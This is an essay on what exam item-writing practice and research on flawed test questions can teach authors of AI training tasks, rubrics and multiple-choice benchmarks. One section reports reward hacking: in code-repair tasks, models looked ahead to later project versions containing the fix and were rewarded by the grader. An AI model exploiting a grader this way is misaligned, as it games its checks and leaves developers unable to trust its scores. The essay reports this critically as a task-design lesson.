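# What Professional Test Development Can Teach Authors of AI Training Tasks and Rubrics

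## What do test developers and AI task authors each have to build?

Test development is the work of planning, writing, checking and trying out exam questions. Testing organisations have done it for about a century, for school tests, university admissions, and medical and nursing licences. AI companies now train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The companies pay many professionals to write the problems and scoring rules, work that looks much like test development.

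Test developers and AI task authors can both write a question that looks fine on the page but rewards something other than the skill they had in mind.

### Items, constructs and validity

Test developers call a question an item. ETS (2022), the American organisation behind the GRE admissions test, uses the word in its fairness guidelines for any "test question, prompt, problem, or task". Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues (2021) give a typical multiple-choice item in *NBME Item-Writing Guide*, a manual from the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which writes exams for American medical students and doctors. The item describes a 32-year-old man whose limbs have grown weaker over four days, who had a respiratory infection shortly before, and who has lost his tendon reflexes. It then asks for the most likely diagnosis. The description and question together are the stem. The answer that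 earns the point, Guillain-Barré syndrome, is the key. The four wrong options, which include poliomyelitis and myasthenia gravis, are the distractors. Experts would find each distractor plausible but still agree that the key is most likely, and the item could not be scored without that agreement.

The question about this imaginary man matters only as a sample of the construct, which is the knowledge, skill or ability that the test is meant to measure. Billings and colleagues write that the purpose of any assessment is to permit inferences beyond its items to the whole domain they came from. They therefore advise a broad sample, typically 100 or more multiple-choice items for a written exam, and warn against a test of general medical practice that contains only cardiovascular questions. Scores on such a test would be a poor guide to general practice even if every question were excellent.

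Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusions and decisions that people base on test scores. Strictly, the word applies to a use of the scores, though people also speak of "a valid test", as ETS does for brevity. An arithmetic test could be valid for placing pupils in a maths class but not for choosing a school librarian.

One of the main threats to validity is construct-irrelevant variance, which means differences in scores that come from anything other than the construct. ETS illustrates it with two versions of a problem for young children. In the first, Ms. Johnson drives into a parking garage, receives a ticket stamped 11:12 a.m., and leaves at 2:15 p.m., and children are asked how long her car was there. In the second, Anika walks into a library at 11:12 a.m. and walks out at 2:15 p.m. Both versions require the same arithmetic, and the answer to both is three hours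 and three minutes. But many children, especially rural ones, have never seen a garage that stamps tickets, and some of them will get the first version wrong for that reason. Their scores will then make them look worse at arithmetic than they are.

Not every gap in scores is a defect of this kind. As ETS points out, a tape measure shows that adults are taller than children, but that doesn't make the tape measure biased.

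### The life of an exam question

NBME (2026) has published an outline of how it makes an exam. With some details from other organisations, the stages run in this order:

1. Blueprint: psychometricians, who specialise in measuring ability, settle with subject experts what the exam will measure and what a score should allow people to conclude.
2. Drafting: committee members write questions in their own specialty, after staff have trained them in how to do it.
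3. Content and editorial review: the committee goes through every question for relevance and clarity, sometimes over several rounds, and editors even out the style until, in the words of NCSBN, the council of American nursing boards, the items read "as though they were written by one writer".
4. Fairness review: reviewers look for content that would put some groups at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the construct, a check that ETS has required for its own materials since 1980.
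5. Pretest: real examinees answer the new question without its counting towards their scores, and ASWB's *The science of measuring competence fairly*, which covers social work licensing, puts the number at hundreds of test-takers per question.
6. Statistical review: psychometricians check whether the question has one clear answer, whether it proved unexpectedly hard or easy, and whether it separates people who understand the subject from people who don't.
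7. Scored use: questions with good data go onto exam forms, which staff assemble so that each form is about as difficult as the next.
8. Monitoring: psychometricians track changes in how test-takers perform on the question, while subject experts recheck it against current practice.
9. Retirement: the question eventually leaves the exam for good, which is where NBME's *Journey of an Item* (2026) ends.

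Developing test questions takes a long time. *Life of a Question*, from ABNM, a board that certifies doctors in nuclear medicine, allots the year between one summer meeting and the next to writing questions and sending them in for comment. A subcommittee edits them as a group only after that. According to NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, developers of the national school assessment write items the year before a pilot test. In most subjects, about 500 students try each item in the pilot.

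In practice, the work also doesn't always strictly follow the numbered order. ETS dropped the word "Review" from the title of its fairness guidelines because it implied that fairness was something to check after the material was finished. ETS wants designers to think about fairness before anyone writes a question.

### What a training task contains

AI task authors have no comparable set of manuals. A good deal of what outsiders know comes from Barber and Denain, who published their account with the research group Epoch AI around the start of 2026. They interviewed 18 people, nine on calls and nine in writing, at startups that build training tasks, newer model developers and the leading labs. The interviewees are unnamed and several of them sell training tasks, so the account is better evidence of what the trade does than of how well its methods work.

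A training task has a prompt, a setting and a grader. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the prompt tells the model to turn a raw dataset into a pivot table (a summary table that groups and totals the rows) showing revenue by region. The setting is a working imitation of Excel and the actions the model can take in it. The grader is a program that compares the finished table with a reference solution. People in the industry usually call the setting an "environment", but they disagree about where the environment ends and the task begins. One imitation spreadsheet can serve hundreds of tasks, and many maths problems need no setting.

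The model then attempts the task several times, and each attempt is called a rollout. Suppose two of eight rollouts produce a table that matches the reference. The grader gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six 0. A common family of training methods, which includes GRPO, compares each rollout with the others in its group. The average reward here is 0.25, so in the simplest version the successes score 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below. The training software uses those differences to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model becomes somewhat more likely to repeat what it did in the two successful rollouts, and somewhat less likely to repeat what it did in the other six. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, the model would learn nothing from the comparison, which gives task authors their own reasons to care about difficulty.

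Code repair works the same way with a different grader. The setting is a copy of a software project, frozen at a point where some of its automatic tests fail. The model edits the code and the grader reruns the tests. This is a very clean check, but one researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions will pass the tests while only some reflect good engineering decisions.

No program can test whether most professional work, such as a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, is any good. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows contractors who write criteria for judging such work. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot's users might ask. Each task took hours and also required an ideal answer and a detailed list of the criteria that make the answer ideal.

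That list is a rubric. A judging model, typically another language model, scores how fully each rollout meets the criteria, and the score becomes the reward. If the spreadsheet prompt also asked for a paragraph explaining the table to a manager, the rubric might require the paragraph to name the weakest region and use figures that agree with the table. Examiners have long used rubrics for essays and practical tests, though in a somewhat different form. ETS describes a rubric as a set of scoring rules that generally describes an answer at each score level, often with sample answers. The contractors in the feature were writing new criteria for every question.

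### Measuring a person and changing a model

An exam item has a stem and a key or rubric, much as a training task has a prompt and a grader, and the developers of both worry about whether the score reflects the skill. But exam items and training tasks have nearly opposite purposes.

ETS defines a test as a sample of behaviour "taken to allow inferences about an individual's knowledge, skill, ability, or other attribute". These inferences usually serve someone other than the examinee, such as a licensing board or a university. Ideally, the test leaves the examinee's abilities unchanged, since a question that altered an ability while measuring it would make the result harder to interpret. A training task, by contrast, is meant to change the model's abilities. The developer may also learn something about the model, but the task succeeds only if it moves the model's weights in a useful direction.

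This makes a flawed training task harder to correct than a flawed exam question. If the wording of an exam question gives away the answer, some students gain a point they haven't earned. Psychometricians who catch the flaw can drop the question and score the exam without it, and seeing the question won't have made any student a worse doctor. Training tasks can have similar flaws. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned models that, in code repair tasks, looked ahead to later versions of the project, where the developers had already fixed the bug. When the grader accepts those rollouts, the update makes the model more likely to look for the fix next time, and deleting the task afterwards does not reverse the update.

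Exams teach too. Billings and colleagues call tests "a powerful motivator" and say that students learn whatever they believe their instructors value. But a student who hears what will be on the exam still chooses what to study, and can decide that a question was silly. In reinforcement learning, the reward feeds directly into the weight update, and the model has no chance to discount a grader's mistakes.

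The same task is often used both to train models and to measure them. Barber and Denain list three uses: reinforcement learning, benchmarking (measuring how capable a model is), and supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer picks out successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. An employee of one startup guessed that its customers request tasks for reinforcement learning perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. When Barber and Denain asked a founder how customers split their use between reinforcement learning and producing model solutions, the founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer". An author may therefore not know whether a developer will use a task to measure a model or to train it. Once a developer has trained a model on a task, the model's score on that task is about as unreliable as a student's score on a leaked exam.

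### Who builds the tasks

Barber and Denain found four kinds of builder. Some startups make only training environments. Older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-labelled data, and their main attraction, in one founder's words, is that "they have the guys". AI developers have their own teams, which one founder saw growing. Software companies are natural partners for tasks built around their products, and probably help to create some of them.

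Mercor is an example of how large this has become. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company has a network of more than five million experts, and says that the same network serves both evaluation and training. Far fewer work on a given day. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts the number at 30,000 contractors, who together earn more than $4 million a day, or roughly $133 each. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys. An attorney would earn the daily average in 20 minutes, so most contractors must work short days, or for much less, or both. Mercor has also bought a company that builds settings. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, reported the purchase in July, and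 Foody says Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of workplace applications for AI agents to practise in.

AI task authors can work in very different conditions from the people who write medical exams. NBME relies on more than 400 selected experts, who start from a blueprint. One of Mercor's contractors, who appears in 凤凰网 under the pseudonym Katya, joined the project with the several hundred question writers and saw it paused two days after she started, then cancelled. Her next offer came with an induction call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was to sign the contract. This is one contractor's experience, and there are surely better-run projects. Still, on that first project her managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and nobody told her what the work was for. She was writing detailed criteria for good answers without a statement of what the questions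 were supposed to measure, which an exam committee settles first.

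## Which rules for writing test questions exist, and what evidence supports them?

Most members of exam committees are nurses, doctors or teachers who have to learn how to write questions. Researchers in educational measurement have compiled numbered lists of advice for them. The lists agree on most points, but they have less experimental support than their confident wording suggests.

### Three lists of rules

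*A Taxonomy of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules* (Haladyna and Downing, 1989) lists 43 rules drawn from 46 textbooks and other sources. Some concern content, such as avoiding trivial material, and others concern the stem, the key or the distractors. The support for each rule is "validity by consensus", meaning roughly that the textbooks agreed on it. This agreement is some evidence, since textbook authors have usually written and marked many questions, but advice can also pass from one textbook to the next without anyone testing it.

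Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, cut the list to 31 guidelines and checked these against 27 textbooks and against 27 studies and reviews published since 1990. A few rules changed. The 1989 list, which Penn State reproduces in the Schreyer Institute's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules*, advised writers to offer as many options as feasible because "more options are desirable". By 2002 Haladyna and colleagues thought three were adequate. The 1989 list also ruled out humour, which the 2002 list permits if it suits the teacher and the class.

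The third list, from Tarrant, Knierim and colleagues' *The frequency of item writing flaws in multiple-choice questions* (2006), is shorter because they had 2,770 questions to check, from five years of exams in a Hong Kong nursing department. They gathered 32 guidelines from the standard sources, tried them on a random 250 of the questions, and kept the 19 that the question writers had broken. Four reviewers then read every question and settled their disagreements in meetings. They found at least one flaw in 1,280 questions (46.2%).

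| Rule | Questions that broke it |
|---|---|
| Use clear, unambiguous wording | 7.5% |
| Avoid negative stems ("which is not...") | 6.9% |
| Make every distractor plausible | 6.6% |
| Leave out unnecessary information | 6.1% |
| Have exactly one best answer | 5.6% |
| Don't make the key the longest or most detailed option | 4.8% |
| Avoid logical cues, such as asking for a drug when only one option is a drug | 4.6% |
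| Don't repeat a word from the stem in the key | 4.0% |
| Ask a focused question in the stem | 3.1% |
| Don't make the options a series of true/false statements | 2.8% |
| Avoid "all of the above" | 1.8% |
| Avoid vague terms such as "frequently" in the options | 1.7% |
| Avoid absolute terms such as "never" in the options | 1.7% |
| Avoid "none of the above" | 1.0% |
| Put numbers and dates in order | 0.9% |
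| Don't leave a blank in the middle of a sentence | 0.5% |
| Avoid options that combine other options ("A and C") | 0.3% |
| Make every option fit the grammar of the stem | 0.3% |
| Don't let the key share the most elements with the other options | 0.2% |

These 19 flaws are the ones found in one department's exams. Each counts equally, though a question with two right answers is surely worse than one with its numbers out of order. The list is nevertheless commonly used to judge questions. Researchers have built it into software that checks questions automatically and have applied it to the multiple-choice questions used to test AI models.

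### The rules that researchers have tested

Researchers have studied the rule about the number of answer options far more than any other. *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items* (Rodriguez, 2005) combined 80 years of this research. Across 27 published articles, going from four or five options to three made little or no difference, on average, to how hard questions were, how well they separated stronger from weaker students, or how consistent the scores were (Rodriguez, 2014). Three-option questions take less time to read, so an exam of the same length can hold more of them and cover more of the subject.

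The extra options do so little because good distractors are hard to invent, and a writer who must produce five options will tend to fill the last places with ones nobody would choose. Rodriguez argues, in a passage reproduced in Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have* (2018), that "in most cases, only three are feasible". *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item* counted the distractors that worked acceptably in three testing programmes and found that questions seldom had more than three useful options, including the correct answer.

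Some of the studies are weak. In *More Evidence in Favor of Three-Option Multiple-Choice Tests* (1993), researchers gave psychology students four-option tests in one semester and three-option tests in the next, with 144 questions otherwise identical. Students scored higher on the three-option tests, even after a correction for guessing. But each semester had different students, so this was not a true experiment.

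The usual objection to three-option questions is that fewer options make guessing easier. Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, replies that a student who guesses at random will average only 33% and would need extraordinary luck to do much better. This is true of long tests, but luck matters more on a ten-question quiz. Over 100 questions, the standard deviation of a random guesser's score is just under five points, so a score of 50 would be about three and a half standard deviations above the average.

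Even this rule has not changed practice very much. The NBME manual still describes questions with three to seven distractors.

The evidence on other rules is more mixed. *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students* (Downing, 2005) summarises earlier research. Studies of "all of the above", "none of the above" and negative stems had given mixed results, while studies of unfocused stems, and of questions whose options are combinations of other options, had mostly found that these formats do harm. Most of the 31 guidelines therefore rest mainly on agreement and common sense. *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, a later literature review, acknowledges that the usefulness of such guidelines "has remained questionable" but still treats following them as a necessary first step.

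Experts can also disagree about the details. Haladyna and colleagues allow a negative stem if the writer uses it cautiously and puts the NOT or EXCEPT in bold capitals. NBME warns that examinees sometimes miss the word "except" even then, and advises rewording the question in positive form.

### Difficulty and ease that have nothing to do with the subject

NBME sorts technical flaws into two kinds. The first kind makes a question harder for reasons unrelated to what it tests, and can confuse anybody. The second gives the answer away to people who are good at taking tests.

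One of NBME's examples of irrelevant difficulty is a question about Down syndrome. It shows the chromosome patterns of five affected children, labelled with Roman numerals, and asks students to rank the parents from highest to lowest risk of having another affected child. The options are five sequences of numerals, such as III, IV, I, V, II. A student who understands the genetics must still remember a ranking, translate it into numerals and compare it with five nearly identical sequences. Some will make a mistake in these steps and be scored as if they didn't understand the genetics.

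In the repaired version, five couples come for counselling, and the question asks which child's chromosome pattern goes with the greatest risk. The five patterns are now the options. This tests slightly less, since students need only identify the highest risk and not the full order. I think that is a good trade for a question that now depends on genetics, and NBME evidently agrees.

Flaws in the second family reward testwiseness, the skill of getting questions right from cues in the test itself. Testwiseness resembles reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. For example, if a stem ends in "an" and only one option begins with a vowel, a test-taker can choose that option from grammar alone. NBME thinks a subtler cue, convergence, is common enough to deserve attention, although Tarrant and colleagues found it in only six of their 2,770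 questions.

NBME's example asks which form of a local anaesthetic works best, and from which side of the nerve membrane. The five options are:

- negatively charged, from inside
- positively charged, from inside
- positively charged, from outside
- uncharged, from inside
- uncharged, from outside

A student who knows no pharmacology can find the answer by counting how often terms appear in the options. "Inside" appears three times and "outside" twice, so the student picks inside. The negative form appears only once, so it is unlikely. That leaves the positive and uncharged forms, and since three of the five options involve some charge, the student picks "positively charged, from inside," which is the correct answer.

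Counting works because people write distractors by changing the correct answer a piece at a time, so its pieces appear more often than any others. NBME's remedy is to balance the terms. Deleting the negatively charged option would be enough here, because each remaining form and each side would then appear exactly twice and counting would be useless.

### Covering the options

NBME also recommends checking a draft question by hiding the options and trying to answer it. If the stem is properly focused, a knowledgeable person should usually be able to answer without them.

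Suppose a stem describes a 58-year-old man with a swollen, painful knee. It gives his medical history and medicines, reports that the joint fluid contains a particular kind of crystal but no bacteria, and asks for the most appropriate drug. A doctor can recognise pseudogout, a form of arthritis, and think of an anti-inflammatory such as ibuprofen before seeing any options. Now suppose the stem only asks which statement about pseudogout is true, and the options deal with heredity, pain, X-ray findings, sex and treatment. A student can't answer this without seeing the options, and even then has to decide whether a claim about how common the disease is in women is more or less true than a claim about how much it hurts, although the two can't be ranked on the same scale.

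When a stem fails the check, the real question is usually in the options. A colleague who covers the options and comes up with a different but defensible answer may also have found a second correct answer.

It has limits, which may be why NBME says "usually". NBME's own repaired Down syndrome question fails it, because the chromosome patterns are in the options and nobody can pick the riskiest without seeing them. The question is still reasonable, so a failure should prompt a second look rather than automatic rejection.

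### What flawed questions did to medical students' results

Downing's is the most cited study of the harm flawed questions do. Downing randomly selected four exams, with 219 questions in total, from first- and second-year courses at an American medical school. Three judges who hadn't seen how students performed marked a question as flawed if it broke any of the 31 guidelines. They marked 100 questions as flawed, and the share ranged from 36% to 65% across the four exams.

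Downing then treated the flawed and sound questions in each exam as two separate tests, which was possible because teachers had set a passing standard for every question in advance. On one exam the flawed questions were no harder than the sound ones, and on the other three they were 4, 7 and 15 percentage points harder.

Of 749 exam results, some from students who sat more than one of the exams, 646 (86%) would have been passes on the sound questions alone and 574 (77%) on the flawed ones alone. The paper's abstract gives 53% and 47%, but those are shares of the combined passes on the two sets, not pass rates.

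Downing concluded that perhaps 10% to 15% of the students tested would wrongly fail because of flawed questions. I think the data support a weaker conclusion. In 102 cases a student passed on the sound questions and failed on the flawed ones, but in 30 cases the reverse happened, as expected when short tests give somewhat random results. Of the net difference of 72 cases, 62 come from a single exam, on which 85% of students passed on the sound questions and 50% on the flawed ones. The difference was small on the other three exams, and on one of them slightly more students passed on the flawed questions. Downing also did not have sound and flawed versions of the same question, so the flawed questions on the exam with the large difference may have covered harder material.

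The flaws had little effect on reliability, the consistency of scores. In three of the four exams, the flawed questions were the more reliable set once Downing adjusted for the number of questions. Flawed questions can still distort scores, because reliability statistics detect only random error. If confusing wording repeatedly trips up the same students, their scores will be consistently too low, and reliability statistics won't reveal it.

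To look for such consistent error, Downing estimated how strongly scores on the two sets would correlate without random error. Two sets that measured exactly the same thing would correlate at 1. The estimates for the four exams were 0.89, 0.90, 0.77 and 1. Subtracting the square of each estimate from 1 gives the share of variation that the two sets do not have in common, which for the third exam is 1 − 0.77², or 41%. Downing attributes this share, which ranges from 0% to 41% with a median of 20%, to the flaws. Some of it could again come from differences in subject matter, which would also lower the correlation.

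Tarrant and Ware (2008), in *The impact of item-writing flaws in multiple-choice questions on student achievement*, examined ten nursing test papers from a Hong Kong department. They found that flawed questions did not disadvantage borderline students and were more likely to harm high achievers. One possible explanation is that a flaw can make strong students miss a question they would otherwise have got right, while weaker students would have got it wrong anyway or might now get it right from a cue.

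### Why the studies disagree

Much larger datasets have not settled the matter. *The Impact of Item-Writing Flaws on Difficulty and Discrimination* (Schmucker and Moore, 2025) covers 7,126 multiple-choice science and maths questions from an American online learning platform, answered by 448,000 school students. Software checked each question against the 19 rules. Questions with more flaws discriminated slightly less well, meaning that they were worse at separating stronger students from weaker ones (a correlation of −0.17). The number of flaws had almost no correlation with difficulty (−0.04).

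Counting a question's flaws is probably a poor way to study them, because a flaw that confuses students and one that gives away the answer can cancel out. Schmucker and Moore found signs of this when they estimated each flaw's effect separately. Questions whose longest option was correct were 0.44 points easier, on a scale where they considered questions below −2 too easy and those above 2 too hard. Questions with "all of the above" were 0.36 points easier, while those with negative wording were 0.41 points harder. When they used a model that weighted each flaw separately, its predictions of difficulty had a correlation of up to 0.47 with the real values, far better than predictions based on the number of flaws.

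This explanation doesn't fit every result. Grammatical cues and convergence should make questions easier, but both were associated with harder ones. The correlation between flaws and discrimination also differed by subject. It was −0.28 in physical science but −0.03 in maths, perhaps because the difficulty of a maths problem comes mostly from the maths itself.

Some of the confusion may come from the software. In earlier trials it agreed with human experts on 94% of individual judgements, but a program that never flagged anything would have agreed on about 93%, because the experts found an average of only 1.31 flaws per question out of a possible 19. The software matched the experts on all 19 rules for only 38% of questions. It is better at spotting "none of the above" than at detecting a much more serious fault, a question with two right answers.

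Moore (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design*, used the same software to test the cancelling explanation directly. Moore sorted the 19 flaws in advance into those that give cues, confuse, or change the structure of the task. The 1,230 questions came from American medical licensing exams, a university course on databases, and primary school maths in China. After adjusting for the length of the question and its options, confusing flaws were associated with response times that were 14% longer in medicine, 19% longer in databases and 29% longer in maths. For a medical question, which takes 86 seconds on average, that is about 12 extra seconds. The other two kinds of flaw had no significant effect on time, although Moore had expected cues to speed people up.

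The result for confusing flaws is probably the most useful in this group of studies, since an examinee who spends longer decoding a question has less time for the rest of the exam. But only about 30 of the 653 medical questions had a confusing flaw. The software also read the Chinese maths questions in machine translation, so it may have flagged wording that no child saw.

Moore also argues that confusing flaws make questions harder by slowing people down, but the evidence for this is less persuasive. In the medical data, questions that took longer tended to be harder, but the overall effect of confusing flaws on difficulty was close to zero. None of the three kinds of flaw had a significant overall effect on difficulty in either the medical or the maths questions. If the flaws' effects on difficulty were cancelling out, separating the three kinds should have revealed effects in opposite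 directions, but it didn't.

The studies also disagree because of how researchers choose their questions. First, studies contain different mixtures of flaws. Nearly all of the flaws in Downing's questions were unfocused or negative stems, combined options, or "all" and "none of the above". None were overlong keys or repeated words, so it is not very surprising that the flawed questions were harder. Second, flawed questions differ from sound ones in other ways. Tarrant and colleagues found flaws in 49% of questions that tested recall or basic comprehension, but in only 19% of those that asked students to apply or analyse something. A study that compares flawed questions with sound ones may therefore partly be comparing recall with reasoning.

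Researchers could measure the effect of a flaw by writing each question in a flawed and a sound version and giving the versions to students at random. Until someone does this for more of the rules, nobody can say with much confidence how many points a given flaw lowers a student's score. The reason to follow the rules anyway is that doing so takes little work. Downing found that five kinds of flaw accounted for 90 of the 100 flawed questions, and most of those would need only a rewrite.

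Rules about form also don't prevent factual errors. Haladyna's 2022 article uses a question about where Panama hats originate as an example of a trick to avoid, because Panama, one of the options, will tempt students. The article gives the correct answer as Chile, but Panama hats come from Ecuador.

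## Do the writing rules still hold when the test-taker is a language model?

Test developers wrote their rules for people, who can be slowed down by confusing wording or helped by cues in the answer options. A language model might handle a badly written question as easily as a well-written one. AI developers need to know whether it does, because they compare models on public sets of multiple-choice questions, called benchmarks, and people without an exam committee's training wrote many of those questions.

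*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control. It also introduced software that checks benchmark questions against the same 19 rules that Tarrant and colleagues applied to nursing exams, and for two other problems. Moore, who co-wrote the study of 7,126 school questions, is also a co-author of *BenchMarker*.

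### How BenchMarker finds flaws

BenchMarker first looks for contamination, meaning that a question is already online and a model may have been trained on it. It searches Google for the question together with its correct answer. GPT-5 then checks whether any result contains the question, word for word or nearly so. A page that only explains the underlying fact doesn't count.

The software also looks for shortcuts, which are cues in the options that let a model answer without the question. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each see only the options, choose an answer, and guess what the question was. A judging model compares each guess with the real question. The software counts an item as having a shortcut if at least two of the three models pick the right answer but guess the wrong question.

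To check for writing flaws, a judging model gets a separate prompt for each of the 19 rules. Each prompt defines the rule and gives three examples that break it and three that don't. Balepur and colleagues tried 23 models as judges and, for each rule, used the one that agreed best with human raters.

There are 8,042 of those human ratings. Members of the team made about half of them, and a second member re-rated a sample and agreed with the first at least 84% of the time. The other 4,123 came from an earlier study of university exams. The team also reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

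| What the judge looked for | Best judge's kappa |
|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 0.61 |
| Writing flaws in AI benchmarks | 0.53 |
| Contamination | 0.44 |
| Writing flaws in student exams | 0.33 |

These figures are moderate. When the contamination check flags a question, it is right 86% of the time, but it misses many contaminated questions because Google's search API returns only some of the results a person would find.

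The judges did worst on student exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, agreed with 86% of the human labels, while a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with 93% because flaws were rare. These figures imply that roughly seven in ten of Gemini's flags were false alarms. An older program called SAQUET, which combines fixed rules with a model's judgement, reached a kappa of 0.48 on the same exams, though its developers had tuned it on them. The older program is probably still the better choice for a teacher checking an exam.

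### Twelve benchmarks

Balepur and colleagues ran BenchMarker on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks and had ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere answer the questions. The last two columns give the average share of questions the models got right.

| Benchmark | Source of questions | Found online | Two or more flaws | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
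| SAT | Student exams | 24% | 25% | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| ARC | Student exams | 38% | 43% | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| AQuA | Student exams | 17% | 44% | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| MMLU | Student exams | 45% | 64% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| SuperGPQA | Experts with a model | 6% | 77% | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| OpenBookQA | Crowdworkers | 4% | 90% | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| PIQA | Crowdworkers | 5% | 92% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Social IQa | Crowdworkers | 0% | 95% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
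| CommonsenseQA | Crowdworkers | 6% | 96% | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| QASC | Crowdworkers | 6% | 97% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | Its own authors | 47% | 97% | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| HellaSwag | Model-generated | 0% | 100% | 0.78 | none |

Questions from student exams have far fewer flaws than questions written by models or by crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay. Part of this gap comes from format. HellaSwag asks a model to finish a passage, so its items break, by design, the rule that the stem should contain a focused question. But unclear wording and implausible distractors are flaws in any format, and both are among the five most common. If the judges also wrongly flagged questions in the exam-based benchmarks, the real gap is wider than the table shows.

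Exam questions are particularly vulnerable because study sites reprint them. Between 17% and 45% of the questions in the four exam-based benchmarks appeared online, compared with 6% or less in every other benchmark except TruthfulQA.

### Accuracy and rankings

Across all benchmarks pooled, the ten models correctly answered 75% of the questions with two or more flaws and 83% of the others. Accuracy on flawed questions was lower in all 11 benchmarks that allow a comparison. The pattern is clearer than the one Schmucker and Moore found among school students, for whom the number of flaws had almost no correlation with difficulty. One plausible reason is that the most common flaws in the benchmarks make a question harder to understand, and few make it easier to guess.

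As with Downing's exams, the flawed questions may cover harder material, so the comparison can't show that the flaws caused the errors. Some of the groups are also very small. Only about 3% of the 409 TruthfulQA questions have fewer than two flaws, so the 0.93 in the table is based on about a dozen questions.

The judges and the test-takers also come from the same families of models. A model that wrongly treats two options as correct may miss the question as a test-taker and, as a judge, flag it for having two right answers. That would produce a correlation between reported flaws and errors even if the wording caused none of the errors.

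Contamination was not consistently linked to higher scores. Models did better on the MMLU questions found online than on the rest (0.85 against 0.75), but in eight of the 12 benchmarks they did slightly worse on the questions found online.

Balepur and colleagues then checked whether flaws change which model ranks highest. Removing either the contaminated questions or those with shortcuts did not change the ranking of the ten models. Removing the questions with two or more writing flaws moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth. GPT-5 fell from first to second, 0.3 percentage points behind Gemini. Removing the same number of questions at random caused smaller changes, and the difference was statistically significant.

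Writing flaws can determine which of two closely matched models scores higher, but the result here doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the better model. Gemini had the best overall agreement with the human raters on writing flaws in benchmarks, so it probably judged several of the 19 rules. Removing questions that Gemini judged confusing could favour Gemini.

### Answering without the question

Models often pick the right option without seeing the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option questions about images, when the model sees neither the image nor the question. Random guessing would score about 10%. People usually conclude that the options contain many clues to the answers and that the benchmark is faulty.

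Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, disagree with part of this. They gave 12 models the answer options without the questions, then read the reasoning that some of them wrote before answering. The models sometimes used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the messiest number. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements, or worked out what the question must have been. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% when it was wrong.

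BenchMarker's shortcut check uses this distinction. Suppose the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. BenchMarker counts only the first approach as a shortcut.

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% had a real shortcut. Across all 12 benchmarks, the ten models were about equally accurate on questions with and without shortcuts.

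The fall from 83% to 6% is less reassuring than it seems. BenchMarker found 47% of TruthfulQA online, so a model that "infers" the question may be remembering it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger say they can't rule this out in their own data, although none of the guessed questions matched an original exactly. And if most test-takers can reconstruct a question from its options, the stem adds very little, whatever the strategy is called.

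The old rules can remove a real shortcut from a question. One ARC question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with a car engine as the key and a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the key without seeing the question by choosing the option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. Haladyna and colleagues advise writers to keep options similar in content. With the key changed to a gas stove, Gemini no longer got it right. This one example doesn't show how often the method works.

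### Repairs that added new flaws

Balepur and colleagues also ran BenchMarker on other researchers' attempts to fix some of these benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with up to ten options per question and many distractors written by language models. Average accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.63, as intended, but the share of questions with an implausible distractor rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%.

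One MMLU-Pro question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and one of the new distractors is "does not change". Both answers are correct, so a model that understands the physics can still lose the point by choosing "does not change". Some of the fall in accuracy must therefore come from broken questions.

Rodriguez's finding that writers struggle to produce more than two good distractors seems to hold for models too. Extra options also don't reliably make a test harder in a useful way. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compared questions with five and 11 options. GPT-4o and the Llama models did about equally well with both on school maths problems, but models generally did better with five on a set of simple reasoning puzzles.

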